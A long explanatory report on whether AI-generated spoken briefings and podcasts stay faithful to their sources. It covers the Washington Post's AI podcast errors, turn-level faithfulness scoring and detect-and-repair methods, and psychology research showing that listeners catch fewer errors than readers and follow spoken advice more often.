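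In the first version, the newspaper is reporting that 12 clinics will close. In the second, only the union leader claims it, and the newspaper may not have checked. Read aloud, the two versions have the same words in the same order. A good newsreader might distinguish them with a pause or a change of tone, but a synthetic voice may not, and a listener could miss the cue even if it did.

The scriptwriter can fix this by rewording the sentence. "The union leader said the plan was a disaster and would close 12 clinics" makes the second meaning clear and is no longer than the original. A model that has learned to write for the page may not make this change, because the quotation marks were enough on the page.

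Layout also helps readers tell who is making a claim. A newspaper can label a piece as opinion, put the writer's name at the top and link to a document, and a reader who loses track of the speaker can look back up the page. A traditional radio report can play a recording of the source instead. In the Post's podcast, the two hosts summarized everything, so a change of voice meant only that the other host had started talking. Because the podcast carried the Post's name, listeners could easily attribute a claim with no named source to the paper.

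Conversation can blur attribution even when the script includes it. Columbia Journalism Review quotes an AI-generated podcast, unrelated to the Post's, about Donald Trump's nomination of Matt Gaetz. One presenter said that Breitbart, a right-wing news site, was emphasizing how the nomination "is, like, you know, this big signal to drain the swamp". A listener can't tell whether those are Breitbart's words or the AI's summary of its coverage. The presenter then credited praise for Gaetz to "people" on social media, which gives a listener nothing to look up.

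The same loss could matter more in an agent's briefing. If supplier B promises five-day delivery on its website, and the agent tells the manager "B delivers in five days", the manager may think the agent checked B's delivery records. Adding "B's website says" could prevent this and takes about a second.

### The missing comparison with text

The Post's experience doesn't establish that audio made its summaries less faithful. A model can invent or misattribute quotes in written summaries too. The Post already offered written AI summaries of the news, according to Digiday, so testers could have produced written and audio versions from the same articles and judged both by the same standard. If the written summaries had failed about as often, the company would have known to work on the summarizing before the conversational format. Neither of Tani's reports mentions such a comparison.

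Nobody measured what listeners believed. Some may have thought a quote sounded odd or checked the article, while others may have repeated an invented quote to a colleague. The people who reported the errors worked at the newspaper and had professional reasons to look for them, so their reports are weak evidence of what an ordinary listener would notice.

### What became of the podcast

The Post kept the AI podcast going through at least the first months of 2026. In February it laid off more than a third of its employees, according to Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs*. The newsroom, which was supposed to help fix the AI podcast, lost more than 300 of its 800 staff. The Post also "all but eliminated" its audio department and cancelled Post Reports, a podcast with a human host that reached almost half a million people a month. Kattleman had told NPR in December that the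 AI product was not meant to replace traditional podcasts, and Podnews doesn't report that the AI podcast caused the cuts.

In May, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an interview with Khosla, described the Post as still experimenting with personalized AI podcasts. A June article by McQuarrie (2026), *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger Audiences*, listed the product as available in the app, though it relied partly on Digiday's launch report. Neither gives a new failure rate, so it isn't clear whether the scripts have improved.

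## Measuring the faithfulness of podcast scripts

The Washington Post's testers passed or failed whole scripts, so their results don't show how much of a failed script was wrong. In *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026) scored scripts one speaking turn at a time. They collected 1,500 documents of 2 to 50 pages, 300 each from the academic, legal, policy, financial and medical domains. They then used five language models (GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, and the 14B, 32B and 72B sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5) to turn the documents into podcast scripts in which an expert answers a host's questions.

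### From turn scores to a document score

For each turn, an AI judge read the document and rated how well it supported what the speaker said. The judge was GPT-4o, and it used a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers defined the scale for human raters roughly as follows:

- 5: the document explicitly supports every claim
- 4: it supports the core claims, and the turn adds only very minor inferences
- 3: the turn has some connection to the document but includes unsupported claims or examples
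- 2: the turn makes several significant unsupported claims, even if they are plausible
- 1: the turn contradicts the document or has nothing to do with it

The document score f is the mean of the turn scores. For a script of m turns with scores r₁ to rₘ:

f = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) ÷ m

Suppose a script about two suppliers has ten turns, of which nine score 5 and one scores 1:

(9 × 5 + 1) ÷ 10 = 4.6

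A script can have an excellent-looking mean score of 4.6 and still contain one bad turn. If that turn gives the wrong supplier as the cheaper one, the manager may sign with the wrong company. A script with six turns at 5 and four at 4 has the same mean but no serious error. Anyone using this method to check briefings should therefore look at the lowest turn score as well as the mean, and read that turn.

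### How the models scored

GPT-4o's scripts had the highest average score, 3.89, followed by Qwen2.5-32B's at 3.75. Qwen2.5-14B's scripts averaged 3.55. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher only up to 32B, as the 72B version did no better.

Very different scripts can average 3.89. They would be dangerous to act on if 28% of turns scored 1 and the rest scored 5, but mostly harmless if 89% scored 4 and the rest scored 3.

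Academic papers had the lowest average score across the models, 3.38, and policy documents had the highest, 4.05. Dutta and colleagues suggest that what a model already knows about a subject affects how closely it keeps to the document. In their example, Google's NotebookLM wrote a script about *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. The script mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy, although ChatGPT didn't exist in 2017.

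If this explanation is right, the model might add less to a briefing on an agent's supplier report, because it has read little about those suppliers. The study didn't test this, but researchers could, using documents that no model has seen. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes a similar test of written summaries. The researchers took their own unpublished paper, asked five models to write an abstract of it, and listed the errors.

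### Checking the AI judge against people

To check GPT-4o's scores, Dutta and colleagues had ten students rate 328 turns from 30 of the documents. More than one student rated each turn, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Agreement among the students was 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has a maximum of 1.

The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the students' scores averaged 0.63, ranging from 0.59 for financial documents to 0.68 for policy documents. GPT-4o's scores therefore account for roughly 40% of the variation in the students' scores (0.63 squared). Some of the rest reflects disagreement among the students.

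The correlation of 0.63 shows how closely GPT-4o's scores rise and fall with the students' scores, but it would be the same if GPT-4o had added a full point to every score. The check therefore supports the comparisons between models and domains more than it supports the figure of 3.89.

GPT-4o was also judging its own scripts, which might have biased the ratings in their favor. When Qwen2.5-72B was the judge instead, it too rated GPT-4o's scripts above its own. Simple self-preference is therefore an unlikely explanation, though both judges could still be biased toward the same style.

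Older automatic measures, which mostly compare the words in a turn with the words in the document, did worse. The best of them had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores. It calculates the share of the turn's words that also appear in the document, so it can score a faithful paraphrase below a false sentence that reuses the document's wording. If the document contains "B is 10% cheaper", the faithful sentence "B costs a tenth less" shares only the word "B" with it, while the false sentence "B is 10% pricier" shares every word but the last.

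Another measure, the share of the document's words that appear in the turn, had a correlation of only 0.14. Even a faithful turn can't repeat much of a 50-page document, so this measure probably reflects mainly the turn's length.

GPT-4o was the best automatic method, but it may still be too inaccurate to approve a briefing on its own. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) warns that AI judges and specially trained detectors still struggle to identify unsupported statements accurately. It is safer to use them to select the turns that a person should read.

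### Newer models

All five models in the podcast study date from 2024. Tests of written summaries give the best indication of how newer models would do, and their results are mixed.

The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) includes three of the same models in a single test of "hallucination", here meaning content that the source doesn't support. The rates were 15.85% for GPT-4o, 16.44% for LLaMA 3.3 70B and 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 6.65%, which suggests progress.

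A harder test by Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, had less encouraging results. Vectara told models to summarize more than 7,700 articles using only the text provided. Its detector flagged hallucinations in 13.6% of the summaries by Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, and in more than 10% of those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, did best at 3.3%. The rates were higher for longer and more complex articles. Vectara has a commercial interest in showing that hallucination is still a problem, but that wouldn't explain why a small model beat the larger ones.

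In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) compared GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a model from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models summarized clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, again under instructions to add nothing. One person rated 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, each from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55. The three models had broadly similar patterns of scores, although unsupported claims were one of the two aspects on which they differed most. With so few summaries and a single rater, the comparison can't show which model is better, but it gives no sign that newer models have stopped adding unsupported claims.

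Percentages from different tests aren't comparable. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports that one large Qwen model had a hallucination rate of 0.97% by one method of counting and 96.0% by another. It attributes the model's last place by the second method to its long answers.

All of these results predate GPT-6 Astra, so how often the latest models add unsupported claims to a podcast script remains an open question.

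### Detecting and rewriting bad turns

Dutta and colleagues also built a method, called catch-n-repair, for correcting a script while a model is writing it:

1. The model writes the next turn.
2. A smaller model, the detector, reads the turn and the document and labels the turn "faithful" or "unfaithful".
3. If the label is "unfaithful", the writing model gets the turn back with instructions to rewrite it using only facts stated in the document, while keeping the conversation natural.
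4. The rewritten turn goes into the script, and the writing model continues from there.

Correcting each turn immediately keeps an error from spreading. If the expert wrongly says that supplier B delivers in five days and isn't corrected, the host may ask how the fast delivery would help with a rush order, and the expert may answer.

To get examples of unfaithful turns for training the detector, the researchers prompted LLaMA 3.1 70B to stray from the document by adding general knowledge, tangents and plausible details. The same model then scored the results. Turns that scored 4 or 5 counted as faithful and the rest as unfaithful, which gave 17,561 faithful turns and 9,436 unfaithful ones. The researchers trained LLaMA 3.1 8B as the detector on most of these turns and kept 3,039 for testing.

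On the test turns, the detector's F1 score was 67.3% for unfaithful turns and 79.9% for faithful ones. F1 combines the share of unfaithful turns that the detector catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because the test set had 1,066 unfaithful and 1,973 faithful turns, the two scores are enough to recover the approximate counts. If E is the total number of mistakes, the definition of F1 gives:

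unfaithful turns caught = 0.673E ÷ (2 × 0.327) ≈ 1.03E

faithful turns passed = 0.799E ÷ (2 × 0.201) ≈ 1.99E

1.03E + 1.99E + E = 3,039, which gives E ≈ 756

The detector therefore caught about 779 of the 1,066 unfaithful turns (73%). It also wrongly flagged about 469 faithful turns, so more than a third of its warnings were false alarms. Any unfaithful turn it misses stays in the script, while a false alarm uses some computing time and may replace a good turn with a worse one.

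The detector might do better if it could see the surrounding conversation, because a reply such as "Yes, all five of them" means little by itself. In *TRILOGUE*, Chun, Aristombayeva and colleagues (2026) tested this on podcast-style dialogues made from news articles. When a model judged English turns one by one, without the article, its F1 for false claims was 72.3%. This rose to 80.3% when the model was also given the rest of the dialogue, and to 91.2% when it was given the relevant sentence from the article instead of the dialogue.

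Dutta and colleagues tried the repair method on 40 new documents, half from the original five domains and half from unrelated areas such as exam evaluations and business practices. The table shows the average scores before and after repair for the best model and the smallest one.

| Model and documents | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original domains | 4.2 → 4.4 | 4.9 → 4.8 |
| GPT-4o, unrelated areas | 4.0 → 4.4 | 4.7 → 4.6 |
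| Qwen2.5-14B, original domains | 4.1 → 4.2 | 3.8 → 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, unrelated areas | 3.7 → 4.1 | 3.4 → 3.3 |

Faithfulness rose by about 5% on average in the original domains and 10% in the unrelated ones. With only 20 documents in each group, a gain of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. The overall improvement is more credible because all five models improved in both groups, and did so again with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge.

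Part of the gain may come from removing small talk. In one of the paper's examples, a host discussing a coursework handout calls human impacts on the environment "such a critical topic these days" and asks why understanding them matters. The repaired turn stays closer to the handout, which counts as an improvement on the 1 to 5 scale, but the original remark would not have led anyone to a worse decision. A short briefing with one speaker has less small talk, so it may gain less from this repair.

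The AI judge also scores coverage from 1 to 5, but it gives one score to the whole script. Coverage fell by no more than 0.2 in most cases. The largest drop in the table, from 3.8 to 3.5, is larger than the same model's gain in faithfulness on those documents. A company using the method should measure both coverage and faithfulness, since a model can make a turn more faithful by saying less.

A model's faithfulness and coverage scores can be far apart. In the main study, LLaMA 3.3 70B was about as faithful as the larger Qwen models, but its coverage averaged 2.75, compared with 4.37 for Qwen2.5-72B and 4.81 for GPT-4o.

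### What a turn score leaves out

The remark about ChatGPT in the NotebookLM script counts as unfaithful even though it is true and a listener might find it useful. This rule suits an agent's briefing, though it may seem too strict for a general podcast. A manager who hears that supplier B "has a good reputation" needs to know whether the agent found that out or the model writing the script added it from its training data, which may be years old.

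*AI-generated podcasts* (2025) describes NotebookLM's answers as a mixture of the source and the underlying model's general knowledge. It adds that some competing services let users edit the transcript before the software makes the audio, so they can remove anything the model added.

The scale also gives a 1 both to turns that contradict the document and to turns that are merely irrelevant, though only the contradictions are likely to mislead anyone. Chun and colleagues separate the two with the labels "true", "false" and "not enough information". In one of their dialogues, a speaker says that investigators found a security certificate belonging to hackers on six servers, but the number in the article is five, so the turn is labelled "false". If the speaker had added something that isn't in the article, the label would have been "not enough information". Most of their dialogues came from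 articles that a model had deliberately falsified, so the share of false turns doesn't measure how often models make such errors unprompted.

An average also doesn't reflect how much harm an error could do. Williams cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical summaries. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, or about 191, and classed 44% of those as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. About 84 sentences therefore had major hallucinations, a number that a mean score would hide.

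A dropped hedge may not lower the turn score. If B is "probably 8 to 12%" cheaper in the agent's report and "about ten percent" cheaper in the script, one judge might give the turn a 5 because the figure is in the report, and another might give it a 3. The score definitions don't mention lost uncertainty. *Lost in Speech* (2026), a benchmark for errors in spoken material, comes closer to covering this problem. One of its error types is a subtle change that distorts meaning or emphasis without stating anything plainly false. It also grades errors as mild, moderate or severe.

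Vague wording can even help a summary score well on faithfulness. *SAUCE* (2026), which scores summaries of conversations, reports that GPT-4o had the highest faithfulness of four models but lower coverage, and that it compressed specific statements into more generic ones. Suppose a report lists four documents that an agent read and one that would not open. A podcast turn that says "The agent reviewed the supplier's documents" would probably score well on faithfulness, and its coverage score might not suffer either if the judge didn't consider the unopened file a main point.

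Finally, Dutta and colleagues scored only the text. Even when a script is faithful, its recording can mislead listeners with a misread number or misplaced stress, which only a check of the audio would catch.

### When the benchmark rewards a good podcast

In *PodBench*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 34 models write podcast scripts for 800 requests, half in English and half in Chinese, each with source documents. Claude Opus 4.5 gave each script up to 100 points for following the user's instructions and up to 100 for quality, which covers depth, structure and natural speech.

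GPT-5.1 did best overall, with 95.5 for instructions and 69.6 for quality, compared with 89.4 and 56.9 for GPT-4o. These scores show that GPT-5.1 writes better podcasts, but not whether its scripts are more faithful to their sources. The judging prompts that Xu and colleagues published include the user's instructions and the script but not the source documents, so a judge working from them alone couldn't tell an invented figure from a real one. The main comparison in *PodEval* (2025), an earlier benchmark, can't measure faithfulness either, because the models wrote from a topic alone, without source documents.

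Some qualities that earn points in PodBench would lose points in the faithfulness study. The largest category, worth 45 points, rewards original insight over plain summary. A speaker who connects a paper to later events, as NotebookLM did with ChatGPT, could gain points there and score a 3 or less for faithfulness. The language category rewards short sentences without formal pairs such as "although... but". Such sentences make speech easier to follow, but a qualification often needs an "although" clause, as in "Although B looks cheaper, two of the quotes are out of date." The rubric also gives credit for admitting limitations, so a writer can satisfy it and keep the caveat.

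On 200 requests, the scoring matched the preference of most human raters 86.8% of the time. But whether people like a script is a poor guide to its faithfulness, even when they are professionals. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Audio Learning Materials for Clinician-Educators*, Yasuhara, Kasai and colleagues (2026) played six doctors two NotebookLM podcasts about medical teaching. The three who taught alongside their clinical work gave both podcasts full marks for usefulness. The three specialists in medical education rated them slightly lower and warned that the content might seem oversimplified. Nobody compared the podcasts with the source papers statement by statement, so the ratings can't show whether the enthusiastic doctors had missed errors.

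The prompt that Xu and colleagues used to generate the scripts forbids the model to use outside facts, which should help faithfulness. It also tells the model not to cite documents aloud with phrases such as "according to the article", and to "internalize information as the speakers' own discussion". This makes the conversation flow, but in a briefing it risks the same loss of attribution that caused trouble at the Post. A company could avoid the problem by asking for speakers who name their sources, because the prompt puts the user's requirements above its own rules.

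## Reasoning from speech and from text

A script that matches the agent's report word for word can still contain a mistake the agent made. The listener is then the last person who can catch it.

Geipel and Keysar (2022), in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, compared how well people catch mistakes and reason when listening and when reading. Their five experiments gave listeners and readers the same words and involved a reported 1,243 people. Human speakers recorded the spoken versions in a neutral tone, and the experiments did not involve AI. Each problem disappeared before people answered it, and both groups typed or clicked their answers.

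### Noticing that a question is wrong

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although the Bible story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In the first experiment, 89 people answered 30 trivia questions, half spoken and half written. Ten questions contained this kind of flaw. The instructions warned, with an example, that some questions might be wrong, and people could click a button marked "Wrong".

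Participants noticed 43% of the flawed questions they heard and 53% of those they read. They did about equally well on the questions without flaws, getting 80% correct when listening and 81% when reading, so the spoken questions don't seem to have been harder to understand.

Of the five experiments, this one has the task closest to what a manager does when a briefing contains a false statement. People gave the tempting answer to 49% of the flawed questions they heard and 37% of those they read, so switching from speech to text would have prevented only about a quarter of these errors.

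The gap also depended on the order of the two blocks, and was significant only among people who listened first. Geipel and Keysar suggest that reading put people in an analytic frame of mind, which carried over when they started listening. Practice could produce the same pattern. If listening lowered scores by 10 percentage points and practice at spotting flaws raised them by 10 points in the second block, people who listened first would score 20 points higher when they read, and people who read first would show no gap.

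The average gap across the two orders would still be 10 points, so the order effect doesn't cancel the main result. But it weakens the paper's argument that if speech merely overloaded people's memory, they would have done worse by ear in either order. Practice could have hidden the effect of overload in those who listened second. The other four experiments avoided this problem by giving each person only speech or only text.

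### Tempting answers in riddles and logic

The second experiment used riddles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a runner passes the person in second place, and the question is what place the runner is in now. The answer is second, but many people say first. Among 353 people in a Chicago laboratory, listeners solved 25% of these riddles and readers solved 35%.

Listeners scored 87% and readers 88% on control questions without a trap, such as what Rudolph's nose did to help guide Santa's sleigh. Geipel and Keysar take the similar scores as evidence that speech was not simply harder to follow. But nearly everyone could answer these questions, so a slight loss of understanding might not have affected the scores, and harder questions would have made a better test.

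The third experiment repeated the comparison in Chinese, whose writing system represents sound very differently from an alphabet. The 389 participants, all from Beijing, tried four riddles with a trap and four problems without one. Listeners scored 26 points lower on the riddles than on the other problems, while readers scored 15 points lower. Some listeners missed parts of the audio because of connection problems, but the gaps were similar without the participants who had missing answers (25 points for listeners and 16 for readers). Listeners also did worse overall. The paper doesn't report how the two groups compared on the problems without a trap alone, so listening may have made those harder too.

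The fifth experiment used syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. People had to judge whether the conclusion followed from the premises, not whether it was true. In one of the paper's examples, all living things need water and roses need water, so roses are living things. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises allow that some lifeless things also need water. A manager who hears that every approved supplier has a safety certificate and that supplier B has one could make the same mistake and conclude that supplier B is approved.

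The 149 participants judged 12 syllogisms each. Readers were right 60% of the time and listeners 54%, where guessing would give 50%. This is the weakest of the five results. The main test gave p = .041, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if speech and text made no difference. A second test, which makes fewer assumptions about the data, gave p = .051, just above the usual threshold of .05. In all 12 syllogisms, the logically correct answer conflicted with common knowledge. Without neutral syllogisms for comparison, the experiment can't show whether listeners relied more on their beliefs, as Geipel and Keysar conclude, or just reasoned less accurately when listening.

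### How much of the gap comes from losing the page

Unlike a reader, a listener can't go back to the start of a riddle. The fourth experiment tested how much this matters, with 386 people assigned to three groups. One group heard the riddles, another read them as ordinary text, and the third read them one phrase per screen, pressing a button for the next phrase, and couldn't return to an earlier one.

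| Presentation | Could go back | Set their own pace | Riddles with a trap | Control questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | No | No | 37% | 87% |
| Text in phrases | No | Yes | 47% | 88% |
| Ordinary text | Yes | Yes | 54% | 90% |

On the riddles with a trap, all three differences between groups were statistically significant. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely the experiment measured each gap:

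- Ordinary text beat speech by 18 points (11 to 25, p < .001).
- Text in phrases beat speech by 10 points (3 to 18, p = .004).
- Ordinary text beat text in phrases by 8 points (1 to 15, p = .034).

Two of these gaps are a point larger than the table implies because they were calculated before rounding. The control questions showed no significant differences.

Readers who couldn't go back lost 8 of the 18 points by which ordinary text beat speech:

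8 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.44, or 44%

The other 10 points, or 56% of the gap, remained even though neither group could go back. Transience therefore seems to explain a little less than half of the gap, but this estimate is rough because the intervals are wide enough that either part could be larger. Each person had five riddles, so 10 points is only half a riddle per person.

Geipel and Keysar conclude that transience alone can't explain why listeners do worse, and the 10-point gap supports them. But the gap combines any effect of hearing itself with the loss of control over pace. People who read in phrases could spend as long as they liked on "second place" before pressing the button, and could reread it while it was on the screen, whereas the recording continued at the speaker's pace.

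An experimenter could separate the two by making each phrase appear and disappear in time with the recording. The syllogism experiment came a little closer to matching the conditions, because both listeners and readers pressed a button before the next premise. Its gap was only 6 points, but the task was so different that the smaller gap may have nothing to do with pace.

Whether hearing itself causes part of the gap would affect how companies design spoken briefings. A pause button gives listeners some control over pace, and a transcript also lets them go back. If hearing is part of the cause, listeners who pause or replay the audio will still have a disadvantage that only reading will remove.

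### Hearing about an unfamiliar technology

Many business decisions involve weighing benefits against risks, with no single right answer. *Language modality influences risk perception* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments on judgments of this kind, with 984 people. Participants read or heard about the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies, such as vaccine strips and a power mat, and rated each technology's risk and benefit from 1 to 9. The third experiment added three familiar technologies: nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food.

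The table shows the average benefit rating minus the average risk rating, so a higher number means a more favorable view.

| Experiment | Listeners | Readers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, new technologies | 2.37 | 1.62 | 0.75 |
| 2, new technologies | 2.03 | 1.50 | 0.53 |
| 3, new technologies | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 3, familiar technologies | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Listeners took a more favorable view of the new technologies than readers did in all three experiments, but the effect was small. In the first experiment, whether people listened or read accounted for about 2% of the variance in the difference between the two ratings. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen listener would have had a more favorable view than a randomly chosen reader about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if listening or reading made no difference.

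The combined result in that experiment was significant (p = .034), but neither rating differed significantly alone (p = .096 for risk and .068 for benefit). In the second experiment, only the risk ratings differed significantly. In the third, both did, and this result is the most convincing because the researchers registered their design and analysis in advance.

The researchers attribute the effect partly to feelings, since listeners also said they liked the new technologies more. But someone who had already decided that a technology was safe might report liking it for that reason, so the ratings don't show that the feelings came first. Attention may also explain the effect. Listeners in the third experiment felt less involved in the task, and if bad points take more effort to absorb than good ones, they may have given the disadvantages less weight. Readers and listeners didn't differ consistently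 in how well they recognized the risks and benefits from the descriptions.

If the result carries over to suppliers, a spoken comparison could slightly favor an unfamiliar supplier, because it would improve the manager's view of that company without changing their view of the current one. Nobody has tested this. The experiments also can't show that listeners judged badly, because there was no correct rating and readers may have been too cautious.

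### Whether listeners think less

Geipel and Keysar attribute their results to how people learn and use language. Children pick up speech without lessons and use it in casual conversation, while reading takes years of instruction and is common in formal settings such as school and work. According to this theory, hearing a problem encourages a quick, intuitive answer and reading it encourages analysis. Geipel and Keysar inferred this thinking from the errors rather than observing it directly, assuming that people who gave the tempting answer had skipped the slower thinking that would have corrected it.

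That assumption is doubtful for the Moses questions. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (*Moses illusions, fast and slow*, 2025) showed 100 people 20 trivia questions on a screen, half of them flawed, and asked for two answers to each. People had to give the first answer within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left them little capacity to deliberate. The second answer had no time limit.

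Accuracy on the flawed questions rose from 20% on the first answer to 36% on the second, so deliberation helped. But in more than half of the cases where the second answer was right, the first had been right too. People can evidently notice that Moses is the wrong name without stopping to think. A listener who misses the error may have failed to recognize it quickly, instead of deliberating too little. Beucler and colleagues didn't test speech, so their results cast doubt on the explanation that listeners do worse than readers because they deliberate less, but not on the gap itself.

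If listeners deliberate too little, a pause for thought should help. It may not help much, because people in this experiment still got 64% of the flawed questions wrong with unlimited time.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that errors are harder to catch when the wrong word is similar to the right one. People with unlimited time noticed 30% of the flaws when the substitute was similar, such as Moses in place of Noah, and 47% when it was less similar, such as Goliath. In a briefing, a mix-up between two similar suppliers may be harder to notice than an absurd mistake. When people answered quickly and fell for the closer substitutes, their confidence averaged 74%, compared with 89% when they answered sound questions correctly. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong, but they were still badly overconfident.

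### Understanding a passage and drawing conclusions from it

Researchers have compared listening with reading for decades, mostly to measure how well people understand a passage. Clinton-Lisell (2021) combined 46 studies with 4,687 participants of various ages. Readers scored 0.07 standard deviations higher than listeners, a difference that was not statistically significant. A gap of that size would put the average reader ahead of about 53% of listeners.

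The type of question mattered more. Readers and listeners did almost equally well on literal questions, which ask what the passage stated. On questions that required an inference, readers scored 0.36 standard deviations higher, which puts the average reader ahead of about 64% of listeners. Similarly, Geipel and Keysar found that listeners did as well as readers on questions without a trap but worse on questions with one. A manager who hears a briefing might therefore be able to repeat every figure in it but be less likely than a reader to notice that two of them conflict. A quiz on what the briefing stated would not reveal this problem.

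Pace may matter here too. Readers had a small advantage (0.13) when they set their own pace. When the experimenters set it, listeners had an advantage of 0.32, but it was not significant. These figures come from different studies with different texts, so they only weakly suggest that control over pace explains part of the advantage readers still had in the riddle experiment when they could no longer see the text.

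Playing the audio while someone reads doesn't seem to improve comprehension much. A second meta-analysis, *Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only?* (Clinton-Lisell, 2023), found no reliable benefit when readers set their own pace. A manager who has time to read the report probably wouldn't understand it better by hearing it as well. The analysis compared the combination with reading alone, so it doesn't show how much a transcript would help someone who would otherwise only listen.

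### No independent replication

No independent team appears to have published a replication of Geipel and Keysar's experiments. The closest tests are two master's theses from the University of Chicago. Keysar supervised both, so they are not independent, and they used different tasks.

In the thesis *Lay Rationalism in Speech and Writing*, Rodriguez-Cruz (2023) had 400 people either hear or read four choices between a practical option and a more pleasant one. In one choice, the practical option was an expensive chocolate shaped like a cockroach, and the more pleasant one was a cheaper chocolate shaped like a heart. If speech encourages people to follow their feelings, listeners should have chosen the practical option less often than readers. Listeners chose it 54% of the time and readers 52%, but the difference was not significant. Listeners also took about 30% longer to answer the choice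 questions, and Rodriguez-Cruz suggests that this extra time could have hidden an effect.

In *To Write or Not to Write* (Brown, 2021), 192 people read or heard three words, such as "cream", "skate" and "water", and had to find a fourth that connected them ("ice"). Listeners and readers each solved 41% of the problems. Listeners remembered more of the last three words, so hearing didn't impair their memory for a very short list. But on three written reasoning questions afterwards, listeners got 70% correct and readers 81%. That difference is hard to interpret because the listeners were older on average, and Brown had excluded nearly half of the people recruited, many of them for writing the words down. Geipel and Keysar gave people similar written questions after the syllogisms and found no significant difference.

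Both theses presented the text at a fixed pace, and neither found a difference between speech and text on its main task. This could be because much of text's usual advantage comes from readers' control over pace. But the tasks could also explain the result, since the chocolate question has no wrong answer and intuition may help with the word puzzles. A better test would repeat the original riddles with text shown at the pace of the recording.

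### From puzzles to briefings

The gap could be smaller in spoken briefings than in these experiments, because riddles and syllogisms are designed to mislead and most sentences in a briefing are not. It could also be larger, because most of the problems were only a sentence or two long. In a two-minute briefing, a listener may have to compare a price with one mentioned 90 seconds earlier, so transience could matter more than it did in the riddle experiment.

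Unlike the participants, managers know their own business, have a reason to care about the answer, and can often replay the audio or open the report. But the researchers in the trivia experiment warned participants that some statements might be wrong and gave them a "Wrong" button, and managers get neither. Without that warning, both listeners and readers would probably notice fewer errors.

The experiments also didn't test whether people notice missing information, a common problem in briefings. The Moses question contains a wrong name, but a manager who hears that supplier B is "about ten percent cheaper" would have to notice that the briefing leaves out the warranty. The experiments can't show whether someone who read the same sentence would be more likely to ask about the warranty.

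## Recommendations that are heard instead of read

Spoken briefings often end with advice, such as "I'd go with supplier B." The listener can follow it, reject it or put off the decision, so researchers can measure reliance by counting these choices. Two groups of marketing researchers have done this with consumer products, and their results seem at first to conflict. Both found that people follow advice more often when they hear it than when they read it, but in one group's research, listeners were also more likely to put off choosing and to turn down a better product.

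### Brownies, blenders and word games

*The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, 2023) reports five online experiments with 6,103 adults. People were more likely to follow a recommendation they heard than one they read, whether the voice was human or automated. The effect appeared in both hypothetical choices and choices with real consequences.

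*Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, a conference poster by the same team, describes four experiments, which may not be identical to the published ones. In one, 396 people chose among three options in several product categories after hearing or reading a recommendation for one of them. The recommendations came either from Google, in an automated voice, or from a person. Listeners followed the advice more often than readers did, whether it came from Google or a person. In another, 778 people chose between two word games and then had to complete the one they picked. Listeners chose the recommended game more often than readers did, and whether the advice reflected one person's opinion or the majority's did not significantly change this effect.

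The poster reports each effect as a regression coefficient, b. For a choice like this, b normally measures a change in log odds, but its size depends on whether the researchers coded text and speech as 0 and 1 or as −1 and 1. The table converts b into an odds ratio under each coding.

| Experiment | b | Odds ratio, coded 0 and 1 | Odds ratio, coded −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product choices (396 people) | 0.631 | 1.88 | 3.53 |
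| Word games (778 people) | 0.382 | 1.47 | 2.15 |

The standard error for the word games suggests which column is right. If 778 people in two equal groups make one choice each, the standard error can't fall below about 0.14 with the first coding or 0.07 with the second. The poster gives 0.073, so the odds ratio was probably 2.15. If half the readers took the recommended game, about 68% of the listeners did:

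2.15 ÷ (1 + 2.15) ≈ 0.68

That would be a sizeable gap. The published experiments may have found a smaller one, since Mariadassou describes the effect as small but consistent in Stanford's account of the research (Reese, 2023, *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen*).

The main reason for the effect can't be that a voice makes the adviser seem more like a person. In a third experiment on the poster, with 724 people, listeners followed the advice more often than people who read it in handwriting, even though the listeners rated the adviser as less human. The explanation had seemed plausible because earlier research found that people judge someone to be more intelligent when they hear the person's words than when they read them.

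People may also act on what they hear without believing it more. In the poster's fourth experiment, 592 people heard or read headlines about bad events in various places, then rated how appealing each place was to visit. The places appealed less to listeners (p = .029), but listeners and readers didn't differ significantly in how much they believed the headlines. Other evidence suggests that hearing does increase belief. *Hearing is Believing*, by Liu, Munz and Longoni, reports six experiments in which 3,679 people found published news articles more credible, and were more willing to act on them, in audio than in writing.

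### Words that disappear

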